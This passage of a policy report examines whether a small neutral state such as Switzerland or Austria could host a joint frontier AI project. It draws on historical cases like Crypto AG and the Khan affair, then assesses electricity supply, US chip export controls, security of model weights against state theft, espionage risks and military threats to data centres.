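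A cautious host would therefore insist on cash or gold, the payments its own auditors would be most likely to notice. A patron using threats would not have to pay, but it would still have to convince the host that one copy would be enough. That would be hard to believe if the project released a better model every few months.

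## How have small host states behaved under pressure?

No state has yet had to guard a shared frontier model, but several small states have held something that foreigners badly wanted. This section uses five cases from Switzerland, the Netherlands and Belgium, chosen because inquiries, court rulings and public disputes left a good record of what each government did. All five became scandals or crises, so they show what can happen but not how often. Hosts that quietly kept their word for decades, or secretly gave something away and were never caught, would not appear in such a list.

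A host state may transfer the asset willingly in return for something, yield reluctantly to a patron, fail to notice that somebody is taking the asset, or refuse to give it up. Among the host states discussed here, only Switzerland was permanently neutral; the Netherlands and Belgium belong to NATO.

| Case | Host | Neutral? | What it held | Who wanted it, or wanted it dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
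| Crypto AG | Switzerland | Yes | A maker of cipher machines | American and West German intelligence |
| Urenco | Netherlands | No | Centrifuge designs | A. Q. Khan, for Pakistan |
| Tinner files | Switzerland | Yes | Nuclear weapon designs | The United States |
| Nexperia | Netherlands | No | A Chinese-owned chipmaker | Its owner and, by some accounts, the United States |
| Euroclear | Belgium | No | Frozen Russian money | The European Commission and several EU governments |

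### Crypto AG and its secret owners

Crypto AG sold machines for encrypting messages to governments in some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020). In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. Some of the machines it exported had strong encryption, while others had deliberately weak encryption that the two agencies could break.

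GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) is the fullest official account of what the Swiss authorities knew. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, questioned 32 current and former officials.

The first warning came in 1977, when the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police turned to the army's signals office, which wanted to examine a suspect machine from abroad but did not get one until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user documentation. The office then concentrated on the security of Switzerland's own machines and had no staff to spare to investigate the original accusation.

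The police investigated again in 1994, after the press reported on Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman whom Iran had imprisoned for nine months on suspicion of spying. They interviewed Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any tampering. The police could trace the company's ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein, and in May 1995 they concluded that they could not establish who the real owners were.

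Since autumn 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service had had reliable information that the firm belonged to American and German intelligence. It nevertheless told the police that it had no sign of this.

Until 1993 the Swiss authorities failed to notice the operation, or at least to prove it. After that, the Swiss intelligence service took part willingly. It collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read messages from the weak machines itself. From the early 2000s it could read them reliably, but only because the American services agreed to share what it needed. GPDel regards this as cooperation between the Swiss and American services, which makes the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what the company did.

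Washington seems not to have needed to threaten Switzerland. The Swiss service could decrypt foreign messages, which improved its standing with other intelligence agencies. If a host secretly passed on model weights, its payment (P) could likewise be a share of the intelligence, which no auditor would find in the national accounts.

The affair is also a problem for any argument that treats the host as a single decision-maker. At any one time, only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew. According to an internal American history of the operation, a member of parliament on Crypto's board revealed the company's owners to Kaspar Villiger, the defence minister in the mid-1990s. Villiger told GPDel that he had probably spoken to the board member about the firm but did not remember hearing about its owners. The committee could not determine whether he had been told, but concluded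 that the service itself had told no defence minister before 2019. In 2017, the director of the service's successor agency had refused even to accept a written note on the subject. Ministers could therefore sign a host agreement in good faith and remain unaware for decades of a leak that three officials had arranged.

More than 26 years passed between the service's discovery and February 2020, when journalists published parts of the American history. Few ministers could expect to still be in office when a secret kept that long came out. GPDel was also lucky to learn as much as it did. The key files survived in a converted wartime installation, but the agency destroyed other records of its dealings with foreign services as late as 2011–14.

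The companies that took over Crypto's business suffered most of the visible damage. The government suspended their general export licences, then left their applications for individual licences undecided while prosecutors investigated. GPDel criticised ministers for overlooking the army's need for secure Swiss encryption, since communications projects worth 2.2 billion francs depended on it.

Experts still disagree about whether Switzerland broke its neutrality. Swissinfo reported that the international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann sees a clear violation, because a permanently neutral state had served as a "sidekick" for American spying. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel replied that the question matters only if the authorities knew, and at least some of them had known since 1993. But the damage to Switzerland's reputation looks modest. The country still hosts CERN and much of the UN,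 and it plans to host a global AI summit in 2027. If a neutral state loses this little when such a betrayal becomes public, L is smaller than the argument for a neutral host assumes.

The committee also pointed out that neutrality had helped the operation. Other countries have little reason to fear Switzerland, so a Swiss company makes good cover for a foreign intelligence service. Swiss law still allowed this kind of joint operation in 2020. The committee asked the government to decide in advance how much freedom the defence ministry should have in such operations and when ministers should be told about them, but did not ask it to rule them out.

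### Khan and the Urenco designs

Urenco is a closer precedent for a joint AI project. Through it, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly developed centrifuges for enriching uranium. One of the plants was at Almelo, in the eastern Netherlands. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven, began work at FDO, a subcontractor of the Dutch partner. Within a week he was visiting the advanced plant at Almelo, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

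Khan took information but no machines. A secret Dutch government report of July 1979, quoted by the online archive Kernenergie in Nederland (2004), concluded that he had been able to gather all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuge technology. He might also have seen drawings of the 4M, the most modern design. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, lists three other models whose designs he probably stole. It adds that experts saw parts of the 4M in Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge, which black marketeers later sold to at least Iran and Libya.

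The Dutch may have noticed Khan's theft after all. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister in 1975, told Dutch radio decades later that he had received information that year that Khan was stealing secrets. According to Dawn, Lubbers claimed that the CIA asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more. Khan went on holiday to Pakistan in 1975 and never came back. If Lubbers was right, the Dutch knew about the theft but yielded to a patron that wanted the thief left alone and had no need of the designs. But this is one politician's recollection decades later, and it moves much of the blame to Washington.

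The other partners found out late. The Dutch opened a criminal investigation only after a German television channel broadcast the story in 1979, according to the Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016). In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had waited four years after learning of the breach to tell London. Margaret Thatcher replied that how well Dutch officials had understood Khan's activities was one of the issues in the Dutch report, but that she had made her concern very clear to the Dutch prime minister, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W* (1980).

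At the end of February 1980, the Dutch government sent its parliament a report that Kernenergie in Nederland describes as a sanitised version of the secret one, with no mention of the 4M. The omission came to light about 25 years later, when the radio programme Argos obtained the original. Members of a joint project would have the same difficulty if they relied on the host to report its own failures, because the host would have reason to delay and to understate the loss.

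A Dutch court sentenced Khan in absentia to four years in prison in 1983, but he won his appeal on a technicality and prosecutors never retried him. The Netherlands suffered even less. The Almelo plant stayed open, and by the end of 2012 Urenco had nearly 30% of the world enrichment market, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Britain and Germany also had stakes in Urenco, so any punishment that hurt the Dutch plant would have hurt them too. The members of an AI project would be in a similar position once they had spent billions on a site.

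The harm fell mostly on countries outside the partnership. *The A.Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) describes Khan as the starting point of a global network. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, he confessed in 2004 to having sold nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. His access in Amsterdam had therefore helped those three governments as well as Pakistan's.

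Pakistan still needed years of engineering and many imported parts to turn the drawings into working machines. A thief with model weights and enough chips could skip that stage.

### The Tinner files

Some of those parts came from Switzerland. Friedrich Tinner, an engineer in the Rhine valley, began supplying Khan in the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco later joined the business. In 2003 the family turned against Khan's network and worked for the CIA, as Albright and Rietz recount in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*. Swiss prosecutors began to investigate the three men in 2004. The files the prosecutors seized contained designs for nuclear weapons.

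Some of the designs were Pakistani, for warheads smaller and lighter than the Chinese model they were based on, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008). The Swiss had no weapons expertise and asked the IAEA for help. The IAEA told them to contact either the United States or the five recognised nuclear powers as a group. The American government began asking for the files in spring 2006.

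According to a 2019 reconstruction in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, the American attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, told the Swiss justice minister, Christoph Blocher, on 12 July 2006 what the files contained. Gonzales wanted Switzerland to drop the prosecution and hand over everything. The United States had little need of the designs, because it has far better ones and a CIA team had already copied the contents of Marco Tinner's computers after breaking into his house one night in June 2003. The US government apparently wanted to keep the designs from anyone else, and to keep the Tinners from describing their work for the CIA in court.

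Blocher proposed destroying the files in Switzerland under IAEA supervision. That would remove the danger without surrendering the papers, and the prosecution would probably fail for lack of evidence. In July 2007 he returned to Washington and met officials including the defence secretary and the heads of the FBI and the American intelligence community. They accepted his plan. He would also ask his colleagues to block a Swiss case against the six CIA officers who had carried out the break-in.

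A justice minister could not settle this alone. The decision needed a majority of the seven-member Federal Council, so the Americans began lobbying other ministers. Samuel Schmid, the defence minister, met privately in Houston with the president's father, George Bush senior. The secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned the foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, and warned that a public trial would endanger relations between the two countries. Within three weeks the Federal Council had refused to let prosecutors pursue the CIA officers. In November 2007 it ordered the destruction of all the seized material.

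The ministers involved do not describe this as yielding to a patron, though it looks like that. Calmy-Rey told the newspaper that she only faintly remembered the call and that an internal report had mattered far more to her. The newspaper reported that her ministry had found documents supporting American complaints about years of Swiss inaction. In its reply to a parliamentary inquiry, Conseil fédéral's *Affaire Tinner* (2009), the government maintained that it had acted lawfully.

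The inquiry had been much more critical. GPDel judged the decision to destroy the bomb designs disproportionate. Its *Fall Tinner* (2009) records that the United States had also suggested a milder solution, in which a recognised nuclear power would hold the designs and Swiss investigators would keep access to them. The Federal Council never considered this option. The Council first examined the risk from the designs 16 months after the justice ministry had learned of them. Even then it could not point to a specific threat, and it did not name any foreign-policy harm that only destroying the designs would prevent.

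Switzerland therefore gave way on the prosecution but officially refused to hand over the papers, and destroyed them all instead. The Institute for Science and International Security thought the United States had probably received some of them first. Destroying the papers let the Swiss government satisfy the United States and still say it had protected its sovereignty. A frightened host of an AI project might similarly wipe the weights, and members without their own copy would lose the model.

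The Swiss government also failed to destroy every copy of the files. In December 2008 a prosecutor found a forgotten set in his office's archive. It filled 39 folders, some of which dealt with building nuclear weapons. The police had made the set in 2006 so that the prosecutors would not have to copy the files themselves, according to GPK und GPDel's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), and further copies had gone to the courts during appeals. The government missed these paper copies in its own buildings despite having every reason to find them, and copies of a weights file would be easier to make and harder to find.

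The IAEA would not take the rediscovered papers, so the choice was again between destroying them and giving them to a nuclear power. *Affaire Tinner* (DFJP, 2009) gives sovereignty and security as the justice ministry's reasons for destroying them. The ministry postponed the destruction until the trial was over and carried it out in 2013.

In September 2012, Swiss judges reluctantly accepted a plea bargain with the three Tinners. Ackermann explains in *Causa Tinner* that a full trial would very probably have ended in acquittals or dropped charges, because the government had destroyed essential evidence.

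### Nexperia and the question of American pressure

In the next Dutch case, the government openly intervened in a working company, the Nijmegen chipmaker Nexperia. Nexperia makes simple components in huge numbers for cars, phones and solar panels. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, ran it.

On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. It allowed him to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe, while production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) reported that officials feared Nexperia's intellectual property would go to China. In October the Enterprise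 Chamber, the company disputes division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, suspended Zhang. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that the court also placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with an administrator.

There is good circumstantial evidence of American pressure. The United States had put Wingtech on its trade blacklist in December 2024. On the day Karremans acted, it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which included Nexperia, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025). American officials had also raised the matter at a meeting with the Dutch in June. According to the website Sea and Job, minutes in court papers show that the Americans urged the Dutch to replace Zhang if they wanted Nexperia off the blacklist.

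Karremans told parliament that he had not acted under American pressure, and the government repeated the denial in January 2026 (Dutch News, 2026). Independent judges, not the minister, removed Zhang, whom the Americans wanted gone, and they had their own reasons. They found that he had made Nexperia order $200 million worth of silicon wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed, and had dismissed Dutch managers, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). The judges said this "bordered on recklessness".

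Both accounts could be true. The Dutch had their own worries about Zhang, and the blacklist made it expensive to leave him in charge. Washington would not have needed to threaten The Hague, because the rule was already a threat (T in the earlier inequality). Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption* reports that the court has since found signs that expected sanctions also influenced Zhang, who changed the company's strategy without consulting the other directors. The public evidence does not show whether Karremans would have acted without the American rule.

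China retaliated within weeks. It banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers feared running out of chips. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. A month later, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote that deliveries had partly resumed but that relations with China had suffered. China and the United States had meanwhile dealt with the chip shortage between themselves. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says only that the government had "taken note" of a trade deal in which China promised the United States that Nexperia's exports would resume.

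The court's measures outlasted the minister's order. In 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation, kept Zhang suspended and left the shares under administration (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*).

The case supports part of the argument for a small host. The Dutch took control of a facility whose production depended on another country, and that country could hurt them immediately. A small state that seized an AI site would similarly depend on foreign chipmakers. But the Dutch government still intervened, using an old emergency law that few investors had probably considered. Members of a project would have to worry about similar laws in any host country, and about who might want the host to use them.

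### Belgium and the Russian money at Euroclear

Belgium resisted its allies to protect the property of a hostile state. Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for investors worldwide, had about €193 billion in frozen Russian assets in September 2025, roughly 30% of Belgium's annual output. The European Commission wanted to use the money to back a €140 billion loan to Ukraine, which Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations.

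Bart De Wever, the Belgian prime minister, blocked the plan for a €140 billion loan to Ukraine at an EU summit in October 2025. Euronews' *Belgian resistance holds up €140 billion loan for Ukraine at EU summit* (2025) reported that he wanted the other member states to share the financial risk in full and provide airtight guarantees. He also objected to what he called a "sort of confiscation" and preferred that the EU borrow the money, according to The Brussels Times' *'I'm just little Belgium,' says De Wever* (2025).

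De Wever feared that sanctions might lapse and force Euroclear to return money it no longer had. Russia might also sue Belgium under a 1989 investment treaty. According to IISD's *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets for Ukraine* (2026), De Wever called the treaty a "Sword of Damocles" and reportedly demanded that every EU country end its own investment treaty with Russia. The Commission included a version of this demand in its proposal. Belgian officials also worried about other kinds of retaliation. Newsday (2025) reported that the defence minister described drone flights over airports and military bases as an apparent spying operation, though nobody had identified the culprits.

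The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, disputed these fears in *The Ukraine Reparations Loan*, which argued that there were contractual, regulatory and legal reasons why Euroclear would not default. In early December the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went to Brussels to persuade De Wever in person. They had a "constructive" discussion but reached no agreement, according to Belga's *No breakthrough on frozen Russian assets after "constructive" meeting with De Wever*.

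Belgium got its way at the summit of 18–19 December. OSW's *A bitter compromise over the EU's financial assistance to Ukraine* (2025) reports that the EU dropped the plan and agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the financial markets. But Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, credits France and Italy with leading the opposition in the end, so a small host that defied all the larger members alone might not do as well.

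The refusal was also conditional. "Give me a parachute and we'll all jump together", De Wever said on the day of the summit, as quoted in AP's *EU leaders gather to discuss a massive loan to Ukraine* (2025). He was asking the other governments to bear the loss (L) Belgium expected, and he would apparently have let them use the money if they had agreed. A patron that wanted a copy of model weights could similarly offer to bear the host's expected loss.

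Belgium had to decide in public, with Russia watching, and could not escape blame. The Swiss intelligence officers who cooperated over Crypto AG could expect nobody to find out. Secrecy may explain the difference between the two hosts better than neutrality does, since Switzerland cooperated despite being neutral and Belgium refused despite being an ally. A request for a covert copy would resemble the Swiss case.

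Belgium remained exposed after refusing. Russia's central bank had sued Euroclear before the summit, and in May 2026 a Russian court ordered the company to pay about $250 billion. Euroclear has since lost a further appeal, according to BRF's *Euroclear scheitert mit Revision vor russischer Justiz*. In November the bank also asked a Belgian court to send a bailiff to Euroclear's headquarters for documents. Its lawyers alleged that Euroclear had worked with EU officials over the summer to change a regulation in its favour, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026).

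Belgium has not let anyone spend the Russian money held there, but it has not let Russia withdraw it either, because EU sanctions forbid that. A member of a joint AI project that fell out with the host's allies could lose access to the project in the same way, even if nobody stole anything. A neutral host outside the EU would be freer to refuse to impose such restrictions, though Switzerland's cooperation on American sanctions and export controls suggests that it would not be completely free.

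In November 2026, the Russian assets were still at Euroclear and made up more than 80% of its balance sheet. Valérie Urbain, the chief executive, warned that no amount of capital would let the company survive a one-sided confiscation, and that the Belgian state, as a shareholder, would have to help pay. According to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026), she said international investors were already beginning to doubt the EU's respect for the law.

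Governments that cannot persuade a custodian can also look for another one. Later that month Fenin and Sechkin (2026), in *Замороженные активы РФ могут передать из Euroclear международной организации*, reported that the EU might move Russia's frozen assets from Euroclear to an international organisation to get around Belgium's objections. The report, published in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, relies on one unnamed European source, so the transfer may not happen.

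## Can a small neutral state power, equip and defend the site?

Even a host that resisted every bribe and threat would have to keep the machines running and keep thieves out. Switzerland and Austria are rich, with reliable grids and good engineers, but a frontier AI site would place unusual demands on either country.

### Electricity

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2 in the United States, had about 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which is the capacity its computers need. Cooling and other equipment add about 20% at an efficient site. Running at full power all year, it would use

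0.946 GW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours = 9,944 GWh

or about 9.9 terawatt-hours (TWh). The Swiss government's *Slight rise in energy consumption in 2025* (2026) puts the country's electricity consumption that year at 58.0 TWh. Austria used 71.5 TWh, according to Oesterreichs Energie's *Stromstatistik 2026* (2026), from the Austrian electricity industry's association. The Austrian figure includes grid losses, which the Swiss one leaves out, so the comparison slightly flatters Austria.

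Colossus 2 is no longer the largest AI data center by power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle as larger in November and an even larger site under construction in Wisconsin. The table adds both sites, along with the 5-gigawatt training run that Belfield projects for 2030.

| Site | IT power | Electricity per year | Share of Swiss use | Share of Austrian use |
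|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 9.9 TWh | 17% | 14% |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 10.9 TWh | 19% | 15% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW | 23.8 TWh | 41% | 33% |
| A 5 GW site | 5,000 MW | 52.6 TWh | 91% | 73% |

These are upper estimates, because no site runs every chip at full power all year. If Belfield's 5 gigawatts already include cooling, the last row falls to 43.8 TWh, or 76% of Swiss and 61% of Austrian consumption. Epoch AI warns that about one in five of its power estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

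Switzerland generated 67.5 TWh in 2025. This left a nominal surplus of 9.5 TWh, almost enough for Colossus 2, but some of that went to grid losses and to pumping water back up to mountain reservoirs. Output also varies a great deal. It fell by 16.7%, or about 13.5 TWh, from 2024 to 2025, which is more than the site would use.

Austria had the same problem. Its hydropower output fell by a quarter, and it went from net exports of 6.8 TWh in 2024 to net imports of 4.1 TWh in 2025. With a site like Colossus 2, it would have needed net imports of about 14 TWh. More than four-fifths of Austria's imported electricity came from Germany and Czechia. A neighbour in a dispute with the project could therefore threaten the site's power supply, though it would struggle to cut off the site without also cutting off Austrian households.

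New power stations would help, but they take time to build. The IEA (2026), an energy agency of mostly wealthy states, reports that Austria is not on track to add the 10 TWh of yearly generation it wants by 2030, partly because of obstacles to getting permits. One site would use all 10 TWh. The project could install its own gas turbines, but all of Austria's gas-fired power stations produced only 9.5 TWh in 2025. Swiss voters might also want a say, since the site would use a sixth of their country's electricity. Geneva held a referendum on CERN, which needed a smaller share.

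A small population is not an obstacle by itself. The United Arab Emirates, which has only slightly more people than Austria, announced plans in May 2025 for a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex (*The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, The Wall Street Journal, 2026). But it has abundant gas and desert, which the Alpine countries lack.

Switzerland or Austria could probably power a site of today's size if the other members paid for new power plants and transmission lines. Neither could power a 5 GW site without rebuilding its electricity system, so a project that started there might have to move its training elsewhere within a few years. A site that only ran finished models could be much smaller. At 100 MW, it would use about 1 TWh a year, less than 2% of Swiss consumption.

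### Chips

Equipping the site with the latest AI chips would require American consent. The United States is by far the largest supplier of these chips, and its export rules apply to them worldwide.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped how much computing power most countries could buy but exempted 18 close partners. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reports that Switzerland was not among them, and that its economics minister, Guy Parmelin, found the categories difficult to understand. Neutrality does not explain the categories, since Ireland is also militarily neutral and was exempt, while Austria and several NATO members, including Poland, were not. But another Swissinfo report noted that Washington does not consider Switzerland an ally, and a permanently neutral state can't change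 that by signing a defence treaty.

Switzerland's cap for 2025–27 was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of chip speed that accounts for the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the whole country could have bought roughly 50,000 of them over the three years. CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* gives the equivalent figure of 16,500 chips a year. CH++, a Swiss group that promotes science and technology, calculates that the 20 largest Swiss companies would use up 60% of a year's quota if each took 500 chips.

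The limit of 50,000 chips would be less than five times the number in the Alps supercomputer, and half the number the European Union wants in a single "gigafactory". Special approval could have raised the limit to the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, under strict American security requirements. Even that many would be far too few for the 2030 training run that Belfield projects.

The cap never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and the law firm O'Melveny advised that chipmakers could keep shipping to countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and the Emirates without additional licences. Meanwhile Switzerland had hired Akin Gump, one of the biggest lobbying firms in Washington, to argue its case on chips.

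The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, made the repeal formal on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document introduced new rules, which took effect immediately, although the public can comment on them until January.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American firm could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than an international consortium could. This is a problem for the MAGIC proposal, which gives Singapore as an example of a host. The new list does not include Switzerland or Austria.

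The other main change matters more for a neutral host. Until November, American controls did not stop a data centre abroad from renting computing power to Chinese customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

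Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a project couldn't avoid the rule by dividing its Chinese users among several buildings. The rule also covers chips that the data centre already has, so an operator that began serving Chinese companies years after buying its chips would need a licence then.

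A joint project in Switzerland could buy American chips fairly freely today as long as Chinese companies were not using them. If China joined and its laboratories wanted more than a tiny share of the machines, the United States would decide case by case whether to allow it. Even a strictly neutral host could therefore be unable to treat China and the United States equally.

Chinese chips might not solve this problem. In 2025, O'Melveny warned that using certain Huawei AI chips without an American licence could lead to enforcement action, because Huawei had probably developed or made them with American technology obtained illegally.

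The rules can also change quickly. Singapore went from needing no licence to needing one in 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. That power would help deter a seizure, but it would also make it harder for the host to refuse an American request.

### Keeping other states from stealing the weights

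*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for an easy target, and level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and level 5 the operations those agencies treat as a top priority. A joint project with a long lead would be a top priority for anyone left out of it, so it would need level 5.

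Reaching level 5 means isolating the networks that hold the weights, building hardware that lets people use a model without access to its weights, and physically limiting how fast data can leave. If the only outgoing line carried 100 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte weight file would take 231 days to send, which would give the project a good chance of noticing the theft.

A slow data line would not stop somebody from carrying out a disk, so the project would also have to guard the building and vet its staff. A company can usually assume that the local police are on its side, but members of a joint project would also have to protect the weights from the host, whose police would control the road outside.

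Level 5 was still a goal rather than an ordinary standard when Nevo and colleagues defined it. In May 2025 the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps some work on level 4. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo then proposed a national American programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

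More detailed plans followed in 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard for level 5, which they describe as security that "could plausibly thwart" the best-equipped attackers. They assume that these attackers are years ahead of publicly known techniques. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for level 5 sites that run finished models. The design divides the system into parts connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. NIST, the American standards agency, has also published draft guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

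Plans like these would let a small host copy a good design instead of inventing one. A training site would be harder to protect than the inference site in RAND's design, since researchers constantly change the code and need to see what is happening inside the model. Another RAND report finds that training methods are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread over code, documents, conversations and people.

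Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. The paper is about a project run by the United States, whose government has some of the world's best hackers and a worldwide intelligence network. The Swiss and Austrian governments could offer much less help.

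### Small services and cities full of diplomats

A small counter-intelligence service can check applicants' backgrounds, train staff to report suspicious approaches and monitor the foreign intelligence officers it already knows about. But it can't follow many people at once. If following one suspect around the clock takes 20 officers, a service with 300 to spare can follow only 15 suspects. A large training site might employ thousands of people, and several foreign services might be trying to recruit them at the same time.

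Small services therefore depend on warnings from larger ones. A larger service would be less likely to warn the host about its own operation or one it hoped to benefit from. In the Crypto AG affair, Swiss intelligence joined the larger services' operation instead of stopping it.

Placing the site near other international organisations would add to the problem. Intelligence officers often pose as diplomats, because a host can expel a diplomat it catches spying but can't prosecute one. In most capitals a foreign state has one embassy where it can place them, but in Vienna it may also have missions to the UN agencies and to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The host can't easily keep these missions small, since it has promised to let member states take part in the organisations' work. The organisations also attract delegates, scientists and officials from all over the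 world, so a spy has many people worth meeting and ordinary reasons to meet them.

Vienna has had a reputation as a center for espionage since the Cold War. In July 2010 the United States and Russia exchanged ten Russian agents for four prisoners at its airport. Austria's main espionage offence has traditionally covered only spying that harms Austria. Under such a law, a foreign agent who recruited an employee of an international AI project might not be guilty of espionage, although stealing the project's files would still be a crime.

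Austria has also had trouble keeping its own secrets. In 2020 a Salzburg court convicted a retired army colonel of spying for Russia for more than 25 years. In 2018 police raided Austria's domestic intelligence service during a political scandal and seized sensitive data. Foreign services became more reluctant to share information with it, and the government replaced it with a new agency in 2021. A small host that lost its partners' trust this way would lose many of the warnings the project needed.

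Washington and London have had serious spies too, so none of this proves that Vienna is worse at protecting secrets. But the US and Britain have much larger counterintelligence services to look for spies.

### Missiles and drones

An enemy that couldn't steal the weights might try to destroy the site. The law of neutrality forbids this if the host is neutral. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Neutrality and security policy* (2026), a neutral state stays out of other states' wars and gives the warring parties no military support, and in return its territory is inviolable. Hosting an AI project could make those obligations harder to meet. If one member went to war and used the project's models to choose targets, its enemy could accuse the host of providing military support.

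Under neutrality law, a neutral state is also expected to be able to defend itself. The Swiss government admits in its factsheet that Switzerland alone "would scarcely be able to defend itself against a strong opponent". It would need partners to defend its airspace or withstand large-scale cyberattacks, and it would have to prepare that cooperation in advance. If Switzerland were attacked, neutrality law would let it fight alongside other states, but it has no alliance that would oblige them to help.

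Switzerland's air defences have improved from a low base. When a hijacked Ethiopian airliner flew to Geneva early one morning in February 2014, Italian and French jets escorted it because the Swiss air force was available only during office hours. Since the end of 2020 Switzerland has kept two armed fighters ready day and night, which is enough to inspect a lost airliner but not to stop a large missile attack. Switzerland ordered five Patriot air-defence systems from the United States in 2022, but in July 2025 the US government told it that deliveries would be late because Ukraine had priority.

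Data centres have already come under military attack. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud facilities and cut off their power. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon told customers drones had directly struck two of them, in the Emirates, and that another had landed near the third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* adds that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

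In September, one damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to The Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI had not signed its lease in the planned 5-gigawatt complex. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers permanently lost their data. In July, Iran had also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but an attacker's claim is weak evidence of what it hit.

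The Gulf cases are an imperfect guide to Switzerland. The Emirates and Bahrain are close to Iran and host American forces, whereas a drone would have to cross several other countries to reach the Alps, most of them in NATO. Geography would give a Swiss site real protection from air attack, but not from saboteurs, who can cross the border by train, or from hackers, who can work from abroad.

Who owned the data centres seems to have mattered at least as much as where they were. Iran struck American facilities in countries that were not bombing it. A joint project with the United States as its largest member might look just as American to an enemy, wherever it was built. In the 1950s, William Rappard objected to CERN because a strategic laboratory would give a powerful state a reason to violate Swiss territory. His objection is therefore more convincing for AI than it was for physics.

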